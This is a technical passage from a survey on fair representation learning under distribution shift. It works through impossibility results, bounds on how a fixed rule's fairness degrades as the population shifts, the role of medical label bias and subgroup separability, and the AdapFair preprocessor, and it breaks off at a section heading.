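A proof sketch goes as follows, for groups that contain people with each label. Since z allows perfect prediction of both labels, "will repay" and "will stay" are themselves classifiers on z. Each must then satisfy equalized odds when the other is the label. Let u be the share of repayers who stay and v the share of defaulters who stay. When repayment is the label, equalized odds makes u and v the same in both groups. In a group with repayment rate π, the ratio of repayers to defaulters among those who stay is

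πu / ((1 − π)v)

When staying is the label, equalized odds also makes this ratio the same in both groups. Since u and v are equal across groups, π must be equal too, and so must the share who stay, πu + (1 − π)v. Each task therefore has the same base rate in both groups, which contradicts the assumption. If u or v is zero, the same argument works with the people who leave, unless the two labels are identical or opposite.

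For example, suppose 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 repay, and in each group 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters stay. Predicting repayment from staying satisfies equalized odds because these rates are the same in both groups. But among those who stay, 86% of group 0 and 73% of group 1 are repayers, so predicting staying from repayment violates equalized odds.

The 2021 version of the theorem did not account for tasks with opposite labels. If z records only whether a person will repay, every rule on z satisfies equalized odds for both predicting repayment and predicting default, even if base rates differ. Lechner and Ben-David (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of Multi-Task Fair Representations*, added the missing condition. They also observe that the key step follows from a 2016 result of Kleinberg and colleagues that equalized odds conflicts with predictive rate parity when base rates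 differ. Predictive rate parity requires people who receive the same decision to have the same chance of repaying in both groups. Unless base rates are equal, no representation can guarantee this for every classifier, even on one task, because a classifier can always approve everyone.

The theorem covers only exact fairness and perfect accuracy on both tasks, and few real representations allow perfect accuracy on even one. A producer who has the labels for one task can still match the groups within each label, as CFair tries to do.

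### How far the population has to move

The proof of Claim 1 uses an extreme population, and Lechner and Ben-David concede that such a selection of applicants may be unlikely in natural settings. They add that any shift is likely to affect fairness to some extent.

The gap in approval rates between groups can grow in proportion to the shift, with no threshold below which a frozen rule is safe. Suppose the rule approves half of each group in Ohio. For the gap to reach 1 in New York, applicants the rule approves would have to replace every refused applicant in group 0, and applicants it refuses would have to replace every approved applicant in group 1. Each group's shift then has a total variation distance of 0.5, and if D was zero in Ohio, the shift bound for flows allows a D of exactly 1. If the same kind of replacement affects only 10% of each group's applicants, the approval rates become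 60% and 40%, so the gap is 0.2.

But the construction always moves the groups in the most damaging directions. In the earlier examples, D stayed at zero with frozen flows when both groups' scores rose by the same amount, and with frozen fair PCA when the difference in means grew longer without changing direction. A large shift can therefore be harmless, and Claim 1 does not show how common harmful shifts are.

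Lechner and colleagues also give an informal example, which supports their claim less well than the proof does. In it, a producer's training set has 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, while a bank branch has 80 applicants from the first group and 37 from the second. They argue that the relevant ratio for fairness is 80 to 37, which the producer could not have known.

The producer does not need to know each group's share of the new population. Demographic parity compares approval rates within groups, so a change in group shares alone does not change a frozen rule's gap. If the rule approves half of each group, it approves 5,000 and 10,000 people in the training set and about 40 and 18 at the branch, and the gap is zero in both cases. The formal claim works because its population has a different mix of people within each group.

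The example does show a problem if the actual set of applicants is treated as the population, as Lechner and Ben-David suggest. With groups of 80 and 37 people drawn at random, the approval rates would typically differ by about 8 percentage points by chance, even if the rule has no gap in the wider population. Exact parity then fails because the people within each group differ slightly from those in the training set. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, report a similar effect in samples of 1,000 people, where the measured fairness of a single fixed model varied widely between samples.

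### Bounds for limited shifts

The main reply to the impossibility argument is to stop requiring the guarantee to hold for every population. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) bound how unfair a fixed rule can become when the population shifts by a limited amount. Their rule maps a person's features, and possibly group, to a decision, so a frozen preprocessor and classifier together count as one rule. The bounds apply to that pair, and a different classifier using the preprocessor's output would need a new calculation.

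Chen and colleagues call a shift bounded if it is limited separately in each group. For each group g, they measure the difference between the group's distribution of features and labels in the source and in the target. The measure can be any that is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. They assume that this difference is at most B_g. Neither this assumption nor their definition of unfairness depends on the groups' shares of the population.

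Their main bound is the worst case:

unfairness in the target ≤ the largest unfairness over all targets within the limits B_g

This is true by definition, and the work lies in calculating the right-hand side. If the worst case never rises faster than L_g for each unit of shift in group g, a simpler bound follows:

unfairness in the target ≤ unfairness in the source + the sum over groups of L_g × B_g

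Suppose only base rates shift, so repayers and defaulters in each group keep the same distribution of features, and let B_g be the most that group g's base rate can change. For each percentage point the base rate rises, the approval rate changes by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so L_g is the absolute value of that difference. The earlier lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in both groups, so L_g is 0.6. If both base rates are 0.5 in Ohio, the parity gap there is zero. If each base rate can move by at most 0.1, the gap in New York is at most 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.12.

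The gap equals this limit when the base rates are 0.6 and 0.4. If only one base rate moves, the gap is 0.06, and if both move to 0.6, it is zero. Like the bound for flows, this one does not depend on whether the groups move together. For a lender that approves 60% of repayers and 40% of defaulters, the bound would be only 0.04. Chen and colleagues describe this as a direct trade-off between accuracy and a guarantee that still holds after the shift.

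To use the bound, a lender has to know how much base rates might change. Measuring this requires labels from New York, which Asiaee and Aryan note are often expensive or late.

For changes in features, Chen and colleagues use the ratio ω between how common a given x is in the target and in the source, within one group. The change in that group's approval rate equals the covariance between ω and the decision. A covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations, and a yes/no decision with approval rate β has variance β(1 − β). Each group therefore adds at most

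√(β(1 − β) × variance of ω)

to the parity gap. They state this for covariate shift, in which the chance of repayment for given features stays the same, but the derivation never uses the labels. It holds for any change in features, as long as the target contains no kind of person who was absent from the source.

In the earlier example with flows, group 1's scores rose by one standard deviation and group 0's stayed the same. The variance of ω is then e − 1, or about 1.72. The table compares the two bounds for a lender whose cut-off is the Ohio mean of z and for a strict lender whose cut-off is two standard deviations higher. Both lenders start with no gap.

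| Lender | Group 1 approved, Ohio | Group 1 approved, New York | Gap in New York | Bound of Chen and colleagues | Bound for flows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off at the mean | 50% | 84% | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Strict cut-off | 2% | 16% | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The bound for flows covers every consumer, so it is the same in both rows. The other bound depends on the approval rate, so it is looser for the lender that approves half the applicants and tighter for the strict one. A producer who does not know the consumer needs the bound for flows, but a lender checking its own frozen system can compute both and use the smaller.

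Some shifts are caused by the decision rule itself. Chen and colleagues model applicants who improve their features to get past a cut-off. Suppose features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the cut-off is 0.5, and members of one group can gain up to 0.1, with a chance of success that falls steadily with the distance they need to cover. Half of those within reach succeed, so the group's approval rate rises from 50% to 55%. The formula Chen and colleagues print for this case would allow a rise of only 1.7 percentage points, because it leaves out the square root in their general bound. With the square root restored, the limit is 13 percentage points.

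### The bounds on US income data

Chen and colleagues then compared their bounds with real shifts. They used about 1.6 million records from US Census Bureau surveys, covering all fifty states from 2014 to 2018. The task was to use ten features to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with sex as the sensitive attribute. For each source population, they trained a linear model and tried many pairs of cut-offs, one for women and one for men.

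The kind of shift in real data is not known in advance, so they first ran a statistical test to find which variables had changed. Between states, four features (type of employer, weekly hours, sex and race) differed far more than the label did. Within a state, the label changed more than any feature between 2014 and 2018. They therefore used the bound for features when moving a model to another state, and the bound for base rates when applying a 2014 model to the same state in 2018.

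For shifts over time, the bound for base rates was always above the actual change in the parity gap and of the same order of magnitude. For shifts between states, the bound for features was useful only for some pairs of cut-offs. In *Retiring Adult*, moving a model between states changed fairness much more than the passage of time did, so a lender moving from Ohio to New York would have the less useful bound for the kind of shift that changed fairness more.

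The assumptions held only approximately in both cases. Neither special case covers a shift that changes features and base rates together. Chen and colleagues warn against simply adding the two bounds, because the second would have to start from an intermediate population that nobody has observed.

### Shifts to people absent from the source

The ratio ω is undefined if New York has applicants unlike any in Ohio, because computing it would mean dividing by zero. Ehyaei and colleagues avoid this by measuring a shift with the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average change in people's features that would turn one population into the other. By this measure, applicants with slightly higher incomes than anyone in Ohio are only a short distance away, whereas under total variation they would count as entirely different people.

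One method calculates a fixed classifier's worst unfairness over all populations within a chosen distance δ of the sample. It certifies the classifier if this worst case stays below a limit. A proof shows how to choose δ so that a certificate based on a sample also covers the population the sample was drawn from.

The worst case can be severe even when the average movement is small, because the movement can be concentrated on people close to the cut-off. Suppose a group's scores have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the lender approves everyone above the mean. If every score rises by 0.1, approvals rise from 50% to 54%. If the same total improvement goes to the people who need the least to reach the cut-off, approvals rise to 78%. Ehyaei and colleagues also allow a stricter distance that limits each person's movement instead of the average, which rules out the second case.

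The certificate does not cover changes in base rates, which matter for lending. Ehyaei and colleagues give infinite cost to changing anyone's group or label, so every population they consider has the same group shares and base rates as the sample. The fixed group shares do no harm, but if incomes rise in one group and more of its members repay as a result, the certificate does not cover the new population, however large δ is. Chen and colleagues' base-rate bound allows these rates to change but requires the distribution of features within each label to stay the same.

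### Unknown tasks in a fixed population

Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021), in *Fair Representation*, give a fairness guarantee for a producer who does not know what consumers will predict. The guarantee assumes a fixed population and covers only tasks that the representation predicts well. They discuss the impossibility results and present their own as showing what is achievable without distribution shift.

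A representation z is α-fair if the statistical distance between the groups' distributions of z is at most α. It is β-discriminative for a task if the statistical distance between the distributions of z for people with y = 0 and people with y = 1 is at least 1 − β. When β is 0, some classifier on z predicts the label perfectly. When β is 1, z may contain no information about the label.

If α and β are both zero, every classifier on z satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds. Because β is zero, repayers and defaulters occupy separate regions of z. Because α is zero, the two groups have the same distribution over z, and therefore the same distribution within each region. The groups then have equal base rates and the same distribution over z within each label.

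The condition on β is necessary, as a small example shows. Let z be high for half of each group and low for the rest, so that α is zero. In one task, a high z means a positive label in both groups, so approving people with a high z is perfectly accurate and fair. In a second task, a high z means a positive label in group 0 and a negative label in group 1. The same rule now has a true positive rate of 1 in group 0 and 0 in group 1, even though z reveals nothing about a person's group. If the groups are equally large, β is 1 for this task, so the guarantee does not apply.

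Shen and colleagues prove that when α and β are small but not zero, each of seven fairness measures is at most a constant times the larger of α and β. The constant depends on the measure, the base rates and the group shares, and a producer can find the exact limits by solving a linear program. This result qualifies Theorem 1 of Lechner and colleagues, which covers only exact fairness and perfect accuracy.

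When groups have different base rates, a classifier that achieves parity must still make mistakes. For example, if two equally large groups have base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 and α is zero, accuracy cannot exceed 90%. Shen and colleagues prove more generally that lowering α raises the smallest possible β.

They argue that the excluded tasks matter less because predictions for them would be inaccurate and people would be unlikely to deploy them. This is reasonable for a consumer who wants accuracy, but a malicious one can discriminate without accurate predictions. Demographic parity is safer here because α alone limits the parity gap for every consumer and task.

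Both α and β describe one population. If the encoder is frozen, a change in base rates alone can raise α, as in the earlier example with a high or low z. Rechecking α in New York requires a sample of applicants and their group membership, and rechecking β also requires their labels.

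## When a shift is the reason to use a fair representation

A change of population, which the sections above treat as a threat to a fair representation, can also be the reason to use one. Suppose a hospital's records link sex to a diagnosis only because its doctors overlooked the disease in women, and the hospital wants a model that doesn't repeat that mistake. A classifier can't learn the link if it can't infer sex from the representation, so hiding sex might make diagnoses more accurate.

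Researchers first used fair representations to equalize decisions between groups, and later also to make predictions more accurate for each group. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that this second use makes sense only if the training data contain a bias that will be absent when the model is deployed.

### Why hiding the group cannot help without a shift

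In this argument, a medical image has two kinds of features. Disease features, such as a shadow on the lung, result from the condition, and group features, such as body shape, result from the sensitive attribute. A dataset is unbiased if a model that already has the disease features predicts the label no better when it is also given the group features.

Jones and colleagues compare a fair representation with an ordinary model, which minimizes prediction error and has no fairness term. They assume that the ordinary model uses the features that help and ignores the rest. A fair representation is *effective* if it removes group information that the ordinary model would have encoded. It is *harmless* if it keeps everything in the features that helps to predict the label on the target data. The proof has three steps:

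1. If the representation is effective, the ordinary model encoded group information, so this information helped to predict the label. The source data are therefore biased.
2. A representation that hides the group can use only disease features. If it is also harmless, the group features have nothing to add on the target data, which are therefore unbiased.
3. The source and target distributions must therefore differ.

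The proof assumes nothing about the network or how the producer trains it, so it applies with or without joint training.

The second step is too strong, because an encoder can use group features to correct disease features and still hide the group. In the earlier toy problem with two features, the sign of x₂ almost reveals the group, and the label is 1 when x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. An encoder that outputs only whether the signs agree uses both features and keeps all the information about the label. It also hides the group, because its output is positive for half of each group. The weaker claim that hiding the group cannot improve on the best possible classifier for the source population is still true, because an encoder can only discard information. Hiding the group might still help a real classifier that has too little training data, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge.

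The loss in predictive performance without a shift can be large. Parikh and colleagues measured it by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive person higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. When they used flows to match the groups overall, AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.79 on Adult and from 0.90 to 0.71 on Dutch census data. Matching within each label lowered AUC much less, to 0.86 on Adult and 0.89 on the Dutch data.

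### The same records with two explanations

Suppose a hospital diagnoses a lung disease from scans, and its records cover two groups of equal size. In each group, 40% of people have a shadow on the scan, and nobody without a shadow has the disease. According to the records, 80% of the people with a shadow in group 0 have the disease, but only 40% of those with a shadow in group 1 do. The scans also reveal each person's group.

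An ordinary model makes the fewest errors on these records by diagnosing everyone in group 0 who has a shadow and nobody in group 1. If an encoder passes on only the shadow, the classifier learns that 60% of people with a shadow have the disease and diagnoses all of them.

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the groups differ in the records. The labels may be wrong for group 1, because a shadow means the same in both groups but doctors missed half of group 1's cases. Or the labels may be right and the disease may present differently, because most shadows in group 1 are harmless scars. The table gives the accuracy for group 1; accuracy for group 0 is 92% throughout.

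| Compared with | Group visible | Group hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's records | 84% | 76% |
| The truth, if doctors missed half of group 1's cases | 68% | 92% |
| The truth, if the records are right | 84% | 76% |

Hiding the group is a large improvement if the labels are wrong, but it does harm if they are right. In both cases, it looks like a mistake when evaluated on the hospital's own records.

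Unlike accuracy, the gap in missed cases improves under both explanations when the group is hidden. The model misses every case in group 1 and none in group 0 when the group is visible, but misses none in either when it is hidden. If most of group 1's shadows are scars, however, hiding the group also leads to a false diagnosis for 24% of group 1.

Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, call this the "no fair lunch" problem. Opposing causal explanations can fit the same training data equally well, and the choice between them determines whether a method is appropriate. Someone who knows how the hospital made its diagnoses has to judge which explanation is right.

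Hiding the group works here despite the wrong labels only because group 0 supplies enough correct ones. If group 1 made up 80% of the records, 48% of all people with a shadow would have a positive label, and the classifier would diagnose nobody in either group.

### How much the inputs reveal

Jones and colleagues propose two hypotheses about shifted data. One is that the value of hiding the group depends on the causal structure of the bias in the training data. The other is that it depends on subgroup separability, which is how easily a model can infer group membership from the inputs.

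The reason separability matters is visible in a formula for the chance of a positive label, given a person's features:

P(y=1 | x) = P(y=1 | x, a=0) × P(a=0 | x) + P(y=1 | x, a=1) × P(a=1 | x)

A model can learn a separate rule for each group if x predicts the group accurately, because one of the two group probabilities is then close to 1. If x carries no information about the group, the model applies the same mixture of the two rules to everyone. In the lung example, an ordinary model would then have used the 60% figure from the start, and an encoder would have had nothing to remove.

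Separability varies widely in medical images. Jones and Glocker report that the AUC for predicting the group ranged from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. On chest X-rays, it was at least 0.92 for age, race and sex. They also relabelled a quarter of the positive cases in one group as negative. Ordinary models became significantly less accurate only where the AUC for predicting the group was above 0.9, and they lost accuracy mostly on the mislabelled group.

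Stanley, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, found a similar pattern in mammograms. They grouped the images by the manufacturer of the imaging machine, and a classifier could tell the three groups apart perfectly. For one manufacturer at a time, they relabelled some images of dense breast tissue as not dense. When they did this for Fujifilm, whose machines produced 2.7% of the images, the true positive rate on Fujifilm images fell from 0.92 to 0.75, while the rates for the other two manufacturers fell by less than 0.01.

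They then assigned images to groups at random, so that no classifier could tell the groups apart, and mislabelled images in one group. The true positive rates barely changed when they used correct labels to set the classifier's cut-off, but fell by about 0.09 in every group when they used the faulty labels. A hospital that hides the group would therefore still need some correct labels to choose its cut-off.

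### Testing the two hypotheses

Jones and colleagues tested both hypotheses on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, which gave eleven pairs of dataset and sensitive attribute. They treated the original data as unbiased and made three biased versions of each training set by altering half of the positive cases in one group, but left the test data unaltered. They compared ordinary training with an adversarial method that matches the groups overall, then repeated the comparison with CFair. They trained each combination from five random starts, for a total of 660 models.

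| Bias | How it could arise | Change to the training data | Effect of hiding the group overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Doctors refer one group for scans at a later stage of disease | Blurred the images | Better accuracy for the altered group when separability was high |
| Prevalence | One group has worse access to healthcare | Removed the cases | Little benefit |
| Annotation | Software extracts labels from medical reports and does worse in one language | Changed the labels to negative | Little benefit |

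With unaltered training data, hiding the group left accuracy about the same or reduced it for both groups in all eleven pairs, as the theory predicts. With biased data, the results supported both hypotheses. Accuracy improved only for presentation bias in datasets with high separability. In datasets with low separability, hiding the group made predictions substantially worse for both groups, possibly because the encoder had to discard disease features along with the group features. CFair showed the same trends.

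Hiding the group helped under presentation bias but was harmful in the lung example, where the groups really do differ in presentation. These results are consistent because Jones and colleagues blurred only training images, so the difference between the groups was absent from the test data, whereas in the lung example it remains when the classifier is used.

The result for wrong labels is more discouraging. The encoder in the example removes information about the group and leaves the shadow intact, whereas adversarial training may damage both. Jones and colleagues tuned the method until the adversary did no better than always guessing the larger group, but this does not guarantee that the group was hidden.

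Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, also found little benefit from hiding the group when labels were wrong. They trained models to outline objects in images and scored each outline by its percentage overlap with the correct one. In photographs of faces, they shrank the training outlines for half the women. An ordinary model then scored 5.5 points lower for women than for men. With three methods that match the groups' representations, the gap was 5.5 to 6.7 points.

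Their own method gives the model each person's group during training instead of hiding it, so the model learns how annotators drew outlines for each group. After training, the model treats everyone as a member of the group with the more reliable labels. This reduced the gap to 0.5 points and raised the average score from 93.1 to 96.8. In the lung example, this would mean applying group 0's rule to everyone, which works even if group 1 makes up 80% of the records. But the designer must know which group's labels to trust, and if most of group 1's shadows are scars, the method does the same harm as hiding the group.

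On images of skin lesions, the matching methods reduced the gap between lighter and darker skin from 19.6 points to between 13.0 and 13.9, but the average score also fell from 81.7 to about 80.

### What changes between real hospitals

All these experiments on wrong labels and other biases used artificial changes to the data. Jones and colleagues explain that a realistic test is hard because it needs biased training data and unbiased test data, and anyone with unbiased data could train on it and would not need to hide group membership.

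Real shifts also change more than one thing. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings*, Schrouff, Harris and colleagues (2022) tested a model that identifies skin conditions on data from the United States and then on data from Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. They also tested a model that predicts long stays in intensive care, and its accuracy gap between the sexes rose from 1 percentage point in general units to 2.7 in cardiac units.

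To find the causes, Schrouff and colleagues drew a graph of which variables influence which. For each variable, they reweighted the two datasets to match on the variables that influence it, then tested whether it still differed. For the skin model, patients' ages, the frequency of some conditions and the images had all changed. In intensive care, the changes included patients' age and sex, their existing illnesses and their treatments. Hiding the group is useful when a misleading link to the group disappears and the disease features still indicate disease in the same way. A producer cannot count on either when so much changes together.

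Schrouff and colleagues also tried to make the intensive care model fairer before moving it, by adjusting its predictions to satisfy equalized odds across age groups. The adjustment cut the accuracy gap in the general units from 7 to 0.8 points, but in the cardiac units it widened the gap from about 7 points to 11.4. This is indirect evidence about representations, because they adjusted only the predictions.

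Yang and colleagues provide the best evidence that hiding the group can help under real shifts. They took chest X-ray models that were nearly as accurate on Boston data as the best ordinary model and used several rules to choose among them. They then measured the gaps in error rates between groups in 42 combinations of outside dataset, diagnosis and attribute. Choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the group gave smaller gaps, on average, than choosing the model with the smallest gap on Boston data. This fits the separability hypothesis, since chest X-rays clearly reveal age, race and sex.

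However, these comparisons measured the gap between groups, whereas Jones and colleagues measured accuracy in each group. The difference matters in one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a model trained in California and tested in Boston. The share of ill patients it declared healthy rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, which opened a gap of 3.2 points. If the men's rate had also risen by 3.9 points, there would have been almost no gap, even though the model would have missed more ill patients.

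Recent papers also report more success at narrowing gaps between groups than at improving accuracy. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) reports much smaller gaps with diagnostic performance "largely preserved", and gives its aim as fairness rather than better overall performance. *Towards Fair Medical AI* (2025) reports a smaller equalized odds gap in predicting lung cancer from CT scans, while the predictions remained strong.

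Such methods may do little harm partly because they leave in much of the group information. In their work with flows, Parikh and colleagues suggest that incomplete removal explains some of the benefits reported for earlier methods. In the CT study, the average error in predicting a patient's age from the representation rose only from 2.7 to 4.2 years, so the representation still revealed age to within a few years on average.

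## Testing frozen preprocessors on a new population

Huang and colleagues found that fair normalizing flows (FNF), CFair and fair PCA did badly on populations other than the ones used to fit them, while their own method, AdapFair, did well. They attribute this to joint training. FNF fits its preprocessor together with a classifier, so they argue that the preprocessor "cannot adapt independently to the shifted distribution". They posted the paper in September 2024 and changed the experiments on shifted data when they revised it in August 2025.

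### Fitting a preprocessor to a fixed classifier

Suppose the lender bought its classifier f from another company and can't retrain it. AdapFair changes the data that goes into f instead. One normalizing flow, T₀, transforms the features of people in group 0, and another, T₁, transforms those of people in group 1. The classifier gives each transformed person a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves everyone whose score is above a cut-off. An optimizer adjusts only the flows, to minimize

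λ × (classification loss) + (1 − λ) × W

The classification loss is large when the scores predict the labels badly. W, the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' scores, is large when the groups' scores are far apart. The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a higher value favours accuracy over fairness.

Although f is fixed, it still shapes the flows. Their parameters affect the loss only through f's scores, so every gradient that trains them passes through f. AdapFair's preprocessor therefore depends on the data distribution, the labels and the classifier, as a jointly trained one does, except that the classifier doesn't change in response to the preprocessor.

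Huang and colleagues call f a black box, but they assume that it returns gradients as well as predictions. This rules out a vendor's online service that returns only a decision. It also rules out a decision tree, because small changes in a person's features usually leave the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

There is also an attribute-blind version, which uses a single flow T for everyone.

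AdapFair's loss doesn't involve the densities that FNF has to estimate, so the preprocessor could be any neural network. Huang and colleagues chose flows because an invertible network can't lose information about a person. When they tried ordinary networks instead, the results depended heavily on the number and width of the layers.

### Comparing the groups' scores

The Wasserstein distance, which Ehyaei and colleagues use to compare populations, here measures the lowest cost of turning one group's scores into the other's. A plan for doing so is a table P whose entry Pᵢⱼ is the share of people to move from the i-th score in group 0 to the j-th score in group 1. Each row adds up to 1/n₀ and each column to 1/n₁, where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the groups. If a move from score i to score j costs mᵢⱼ, then

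W = the smallest value, over all plans P, of the sum of Pᵢⱼ × mᵢⱼ

Suppose three people in group 0 have scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and three in group 1 have scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The plan that moves the scores least pairs them in order, from lowest to highest. If we measure each move by its length, the moves are 0.1, 0 and 0.2, and the distance between the groups is their average, 0.1.

*Wasserstein Fair Classification* (Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2019) proves that this number equals the demographic parity gap averaged over all cut-offs between 0 and 1. In the example, a cut-off between 0.2 and 0.3 approves two of the three people in group 0 and everyone in group 1. A cut-off between 0.7 and 0.9 approves nobody in group 0 and one person in group 1. The gap is one third in both ranges and zero everywhere else. The two ranges cover 0.3 of the scale, so the average gap is 0.1.

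Jiang and colleagues call it *strong demographic parity* when scores have the same distribution in both groups, so that approval rates match at every cut-off. Ordinary demographic parity requires them to match only at the cut-off in use. In the example, it holds at 0.6 but fails at 0.8, so a lender that raised its cut-off from 0.6 to 0.8 would create a gap without changing its classifier. Jiang and colleagues aim for strong parity by adding the distance to the loss of a logistic regression model, or by adjusting a model's scores afterwards. AdapFair changes the model's inputs instead.

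AdapFair measures each move by the square of its length, so W in the example is (0.01 + 0 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.017. The usual Wasserstein-2 distance is the square root of W. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) shows that strong demographic parity holds exactly when this distance is zero.

A small W is a weaker result than a W of zero, because the gap between groups can still be large at a particular cut-off. Suppose everyone in group 0 scores 0.49 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.51. W is only 0.0004, but a lender with a cut-off of 0.5 approves nobody in group 0 and everybody in group 1. The average gap over all cut-offs is only 0.02, but the lender uses just one cut-off. A small statistical distance D would rule this case out, because D limits the gap on every yes/no test.

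The Wasserstein distance has the advantage of helping an optimizer when the groups are far apart. If everyone in group 0 scores 0.1 and everyone in group 1 scores 0.9, D is 1 and the KL divergence, which FNF uses, is infinite. Moving the scores to 0.4 and 0.6 changes neither value, but it reduces W from 0.64 to 0.04, which gives the optimizer a measure of its progress. Huang and colleagues expect this to make training more stable than with FNF's loss.

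Finding the best plan can be slow, because with 1,000 people in each group the table has a million entries. AdapFair uses the Sinkhorn approximation, which adds a term favoring plans that spread each person's move over many destinations. This makes the problem smooth and much faster to solve, but slightly blurs the plan. AdapFair uses the "sharp" version, which finds the blurred plan and then evaluates it without the added term. *Differential Properties of Sinkhorn Approximation for Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (Luise, Rudi and colleagues, 2018) proves that if the term has weight 1/ε, the error is at most a constant times e^(−ε). Keeping the term gives a bound that shrinks only in proportion to 1/ε.

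The approximation is not strictly necessary for a yes/no decision, because each person has a single score and sorting each group by score gives the exact plan, as in the example. Sorting no longer works when a classifier gives each person several scores, such as one for each possible diagnosis. Huang and colleagues suggest extending AdapFair to that case.

### Fairness for one classifier

AdapFair compares only the scores that the classifier f produces, so it gives no guarantee for any other classifier. Suppose there are two features, income and years in the current job, and only income differs between the groups. If f reads only its first input, income, then a flow that swaps the two features satisfies strong demographic parity. But income remains as the second coordinate, and another lender could use it to tell the groups apart.

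This is unavoidable in the attribute-blind version, because applying the same invertible map to everyone leaves D unchanged. Using two flows can reduce D, but the loss does not require this. FNF's limit on D, by contrast, covers every classifier a consumer might train.

This doesn't matter to a lender that will only ever use f, but it defeats the purpose for a data producer who publishes z for others to use. It also affects how to read the comparisons between methods, because each experiment measures the gap of only one classifier per method. That gap is close to what AdapFair minimizes, and the experiments don't take into account that FNF also limits the gaps of all other classifiers.

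### Adapting to new requirements without a shift

Huang and colleagues first compared the methods on data from a single population, using records of crime in US communities and of law school admissions. AdapFair balanced accuracy and fairness well on both datasets, although FNF was slightly better in one comparison.

They then used AdapFair to change the fairness criterion of a classifier that was already trained. The CFair classifier they trained on the crime data had a demographic parity gap of about 0.3, which they describe as residual unfairness. They kept this classifier fixed and reduced the gap by fitting AdapFair's flows in front of it.

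CFair aims at equalized odds, which leaves a parity gap when base rates differ, so the original gap doesn't mean that CFair had failed. The base rates of the two groups of communities are 18.2% and 73.0%, a difference of 55 percentage points. With equalized odds, a classifier whose true and false positive rates differ by about 0.55 would therefore have a parity gap of about 0.3. For the same reason, reducing the gap to zero must break equalized odds unless the classifier does no better than chance. Huang and colleagues report the new parity gap and accuracy but not the effect on equalized odds, so the experiment shows that AdapFair can exchange one criterion for another, but not that it can add one while keeping the other.

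The largest classifier they tried was DenseNet-201, an image network with about 20 million parameters. Its task was to recognize common moles in images from ISIC, a public collection of close-up photographs of skin lesions. Before the adjustment, it was 74.9% accurate.

| Sensitive attribute | Base rates of the two groups (test data) | Parity gap before | Parity gap after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
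| Skin tone | 33.9% and 56.1% | 0.171 | 0.047 | 74.8% |
| Sex | 42.9% and 42.2% | 0.117 | 0.062 | 75.9% |
| Age | 62.3% and 18.8% | 0.310 | 0.035 | 66.0% |

For skin tone, AdapFair removed most of the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. For age, it reduced the gap even further, but accuracy fell by 8.9 percentage points. Much of that loss may be an unavoidable result of reducing the gap. Lesions are far more often moles in people under 60 than in older people, and the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference in their base rates minus the parity gap. With any preprocessor, that minimum is 0.40 for age and less than half that for skin tone.

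These experiments support the claim that a producer can fit a preprocessor to a large existing model. They don't involve a new population, so they don't show how any of the methods behaves under distribution shift.

### Men to women, Michigan to Alabama

The revised paper tests two shifts. The first uses the Health insurance records, with men as the source and women as the target. The sensitive attribute is age, split at 60, and a positive label means a patient's records show none of the illnesses in the Charlson index, a measure of mortality risk. The second uses US census survey data on income, with Michigan as the source and Alabama as the target. The sensitive attribute is sex, and a positive label means an income above $50,000.

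For each shift, Huang and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier on the source and kept it fixed for AdapFair. They fitted FNF, CFair and fair PCA on the source, along with a classifier for each, and applied them unchanged to the target. They also included post-processing methods, which leave the data alone and adjust a classifier's predictions to make them fairer.

The base rates in the training data changed little in either case.

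| Population | Overall | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health, men (source) | 71.0% | 81.4% (under 60) | 49.7% (60 and over) |
| Health, women (target) | 71.4% | 83.0% (under 60) | 51.4% (60 and over) |
| Income, Michigan (source) | 33.9% | 42.4% (men) | 24.4% (women) |
| Income, Alabama (target) | 30.7% | 40.1% (men) | 20.4% (women) |

If nothing else had changed, the parity gap of a frozen classifier that does at least as well as chance in both groups could have changed by at most 1.7 percentage points on Health and 4.0 on income. Any larger change must have come from a change in the features of people who share a group and a label, which CFair does not protect against.

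Huang and colleagues plot accuracy against fairness, averaging each point over five runs. Both versions of AdapFair had small gaps in demographic parity and equal opportunity on both targets and lost little accuracy. FNF did poorly, and CFair and fair PCA did not reliably stay fair. Post-processing worked moderately well on Health but failed on income because the ordinary classifier's predictions collapsed in Alabama.

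AdapFair, by contrast, was accurate in Alabama with a classifier of the same kind, also trained in Michigan and never retrained. The information this classifier lacked about who earns more than $50,000 in Alabama must have entered through the flows. A flow can supply it by changing people's inputs before they reach the classifier. For example, if f approves everyone with a positive input and all its decisions are wrong, a preprocessor that reverses the input's sign makes them all correct. An optimizer needs labels from the new population to find that correction.

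### Which data the preprocessor used

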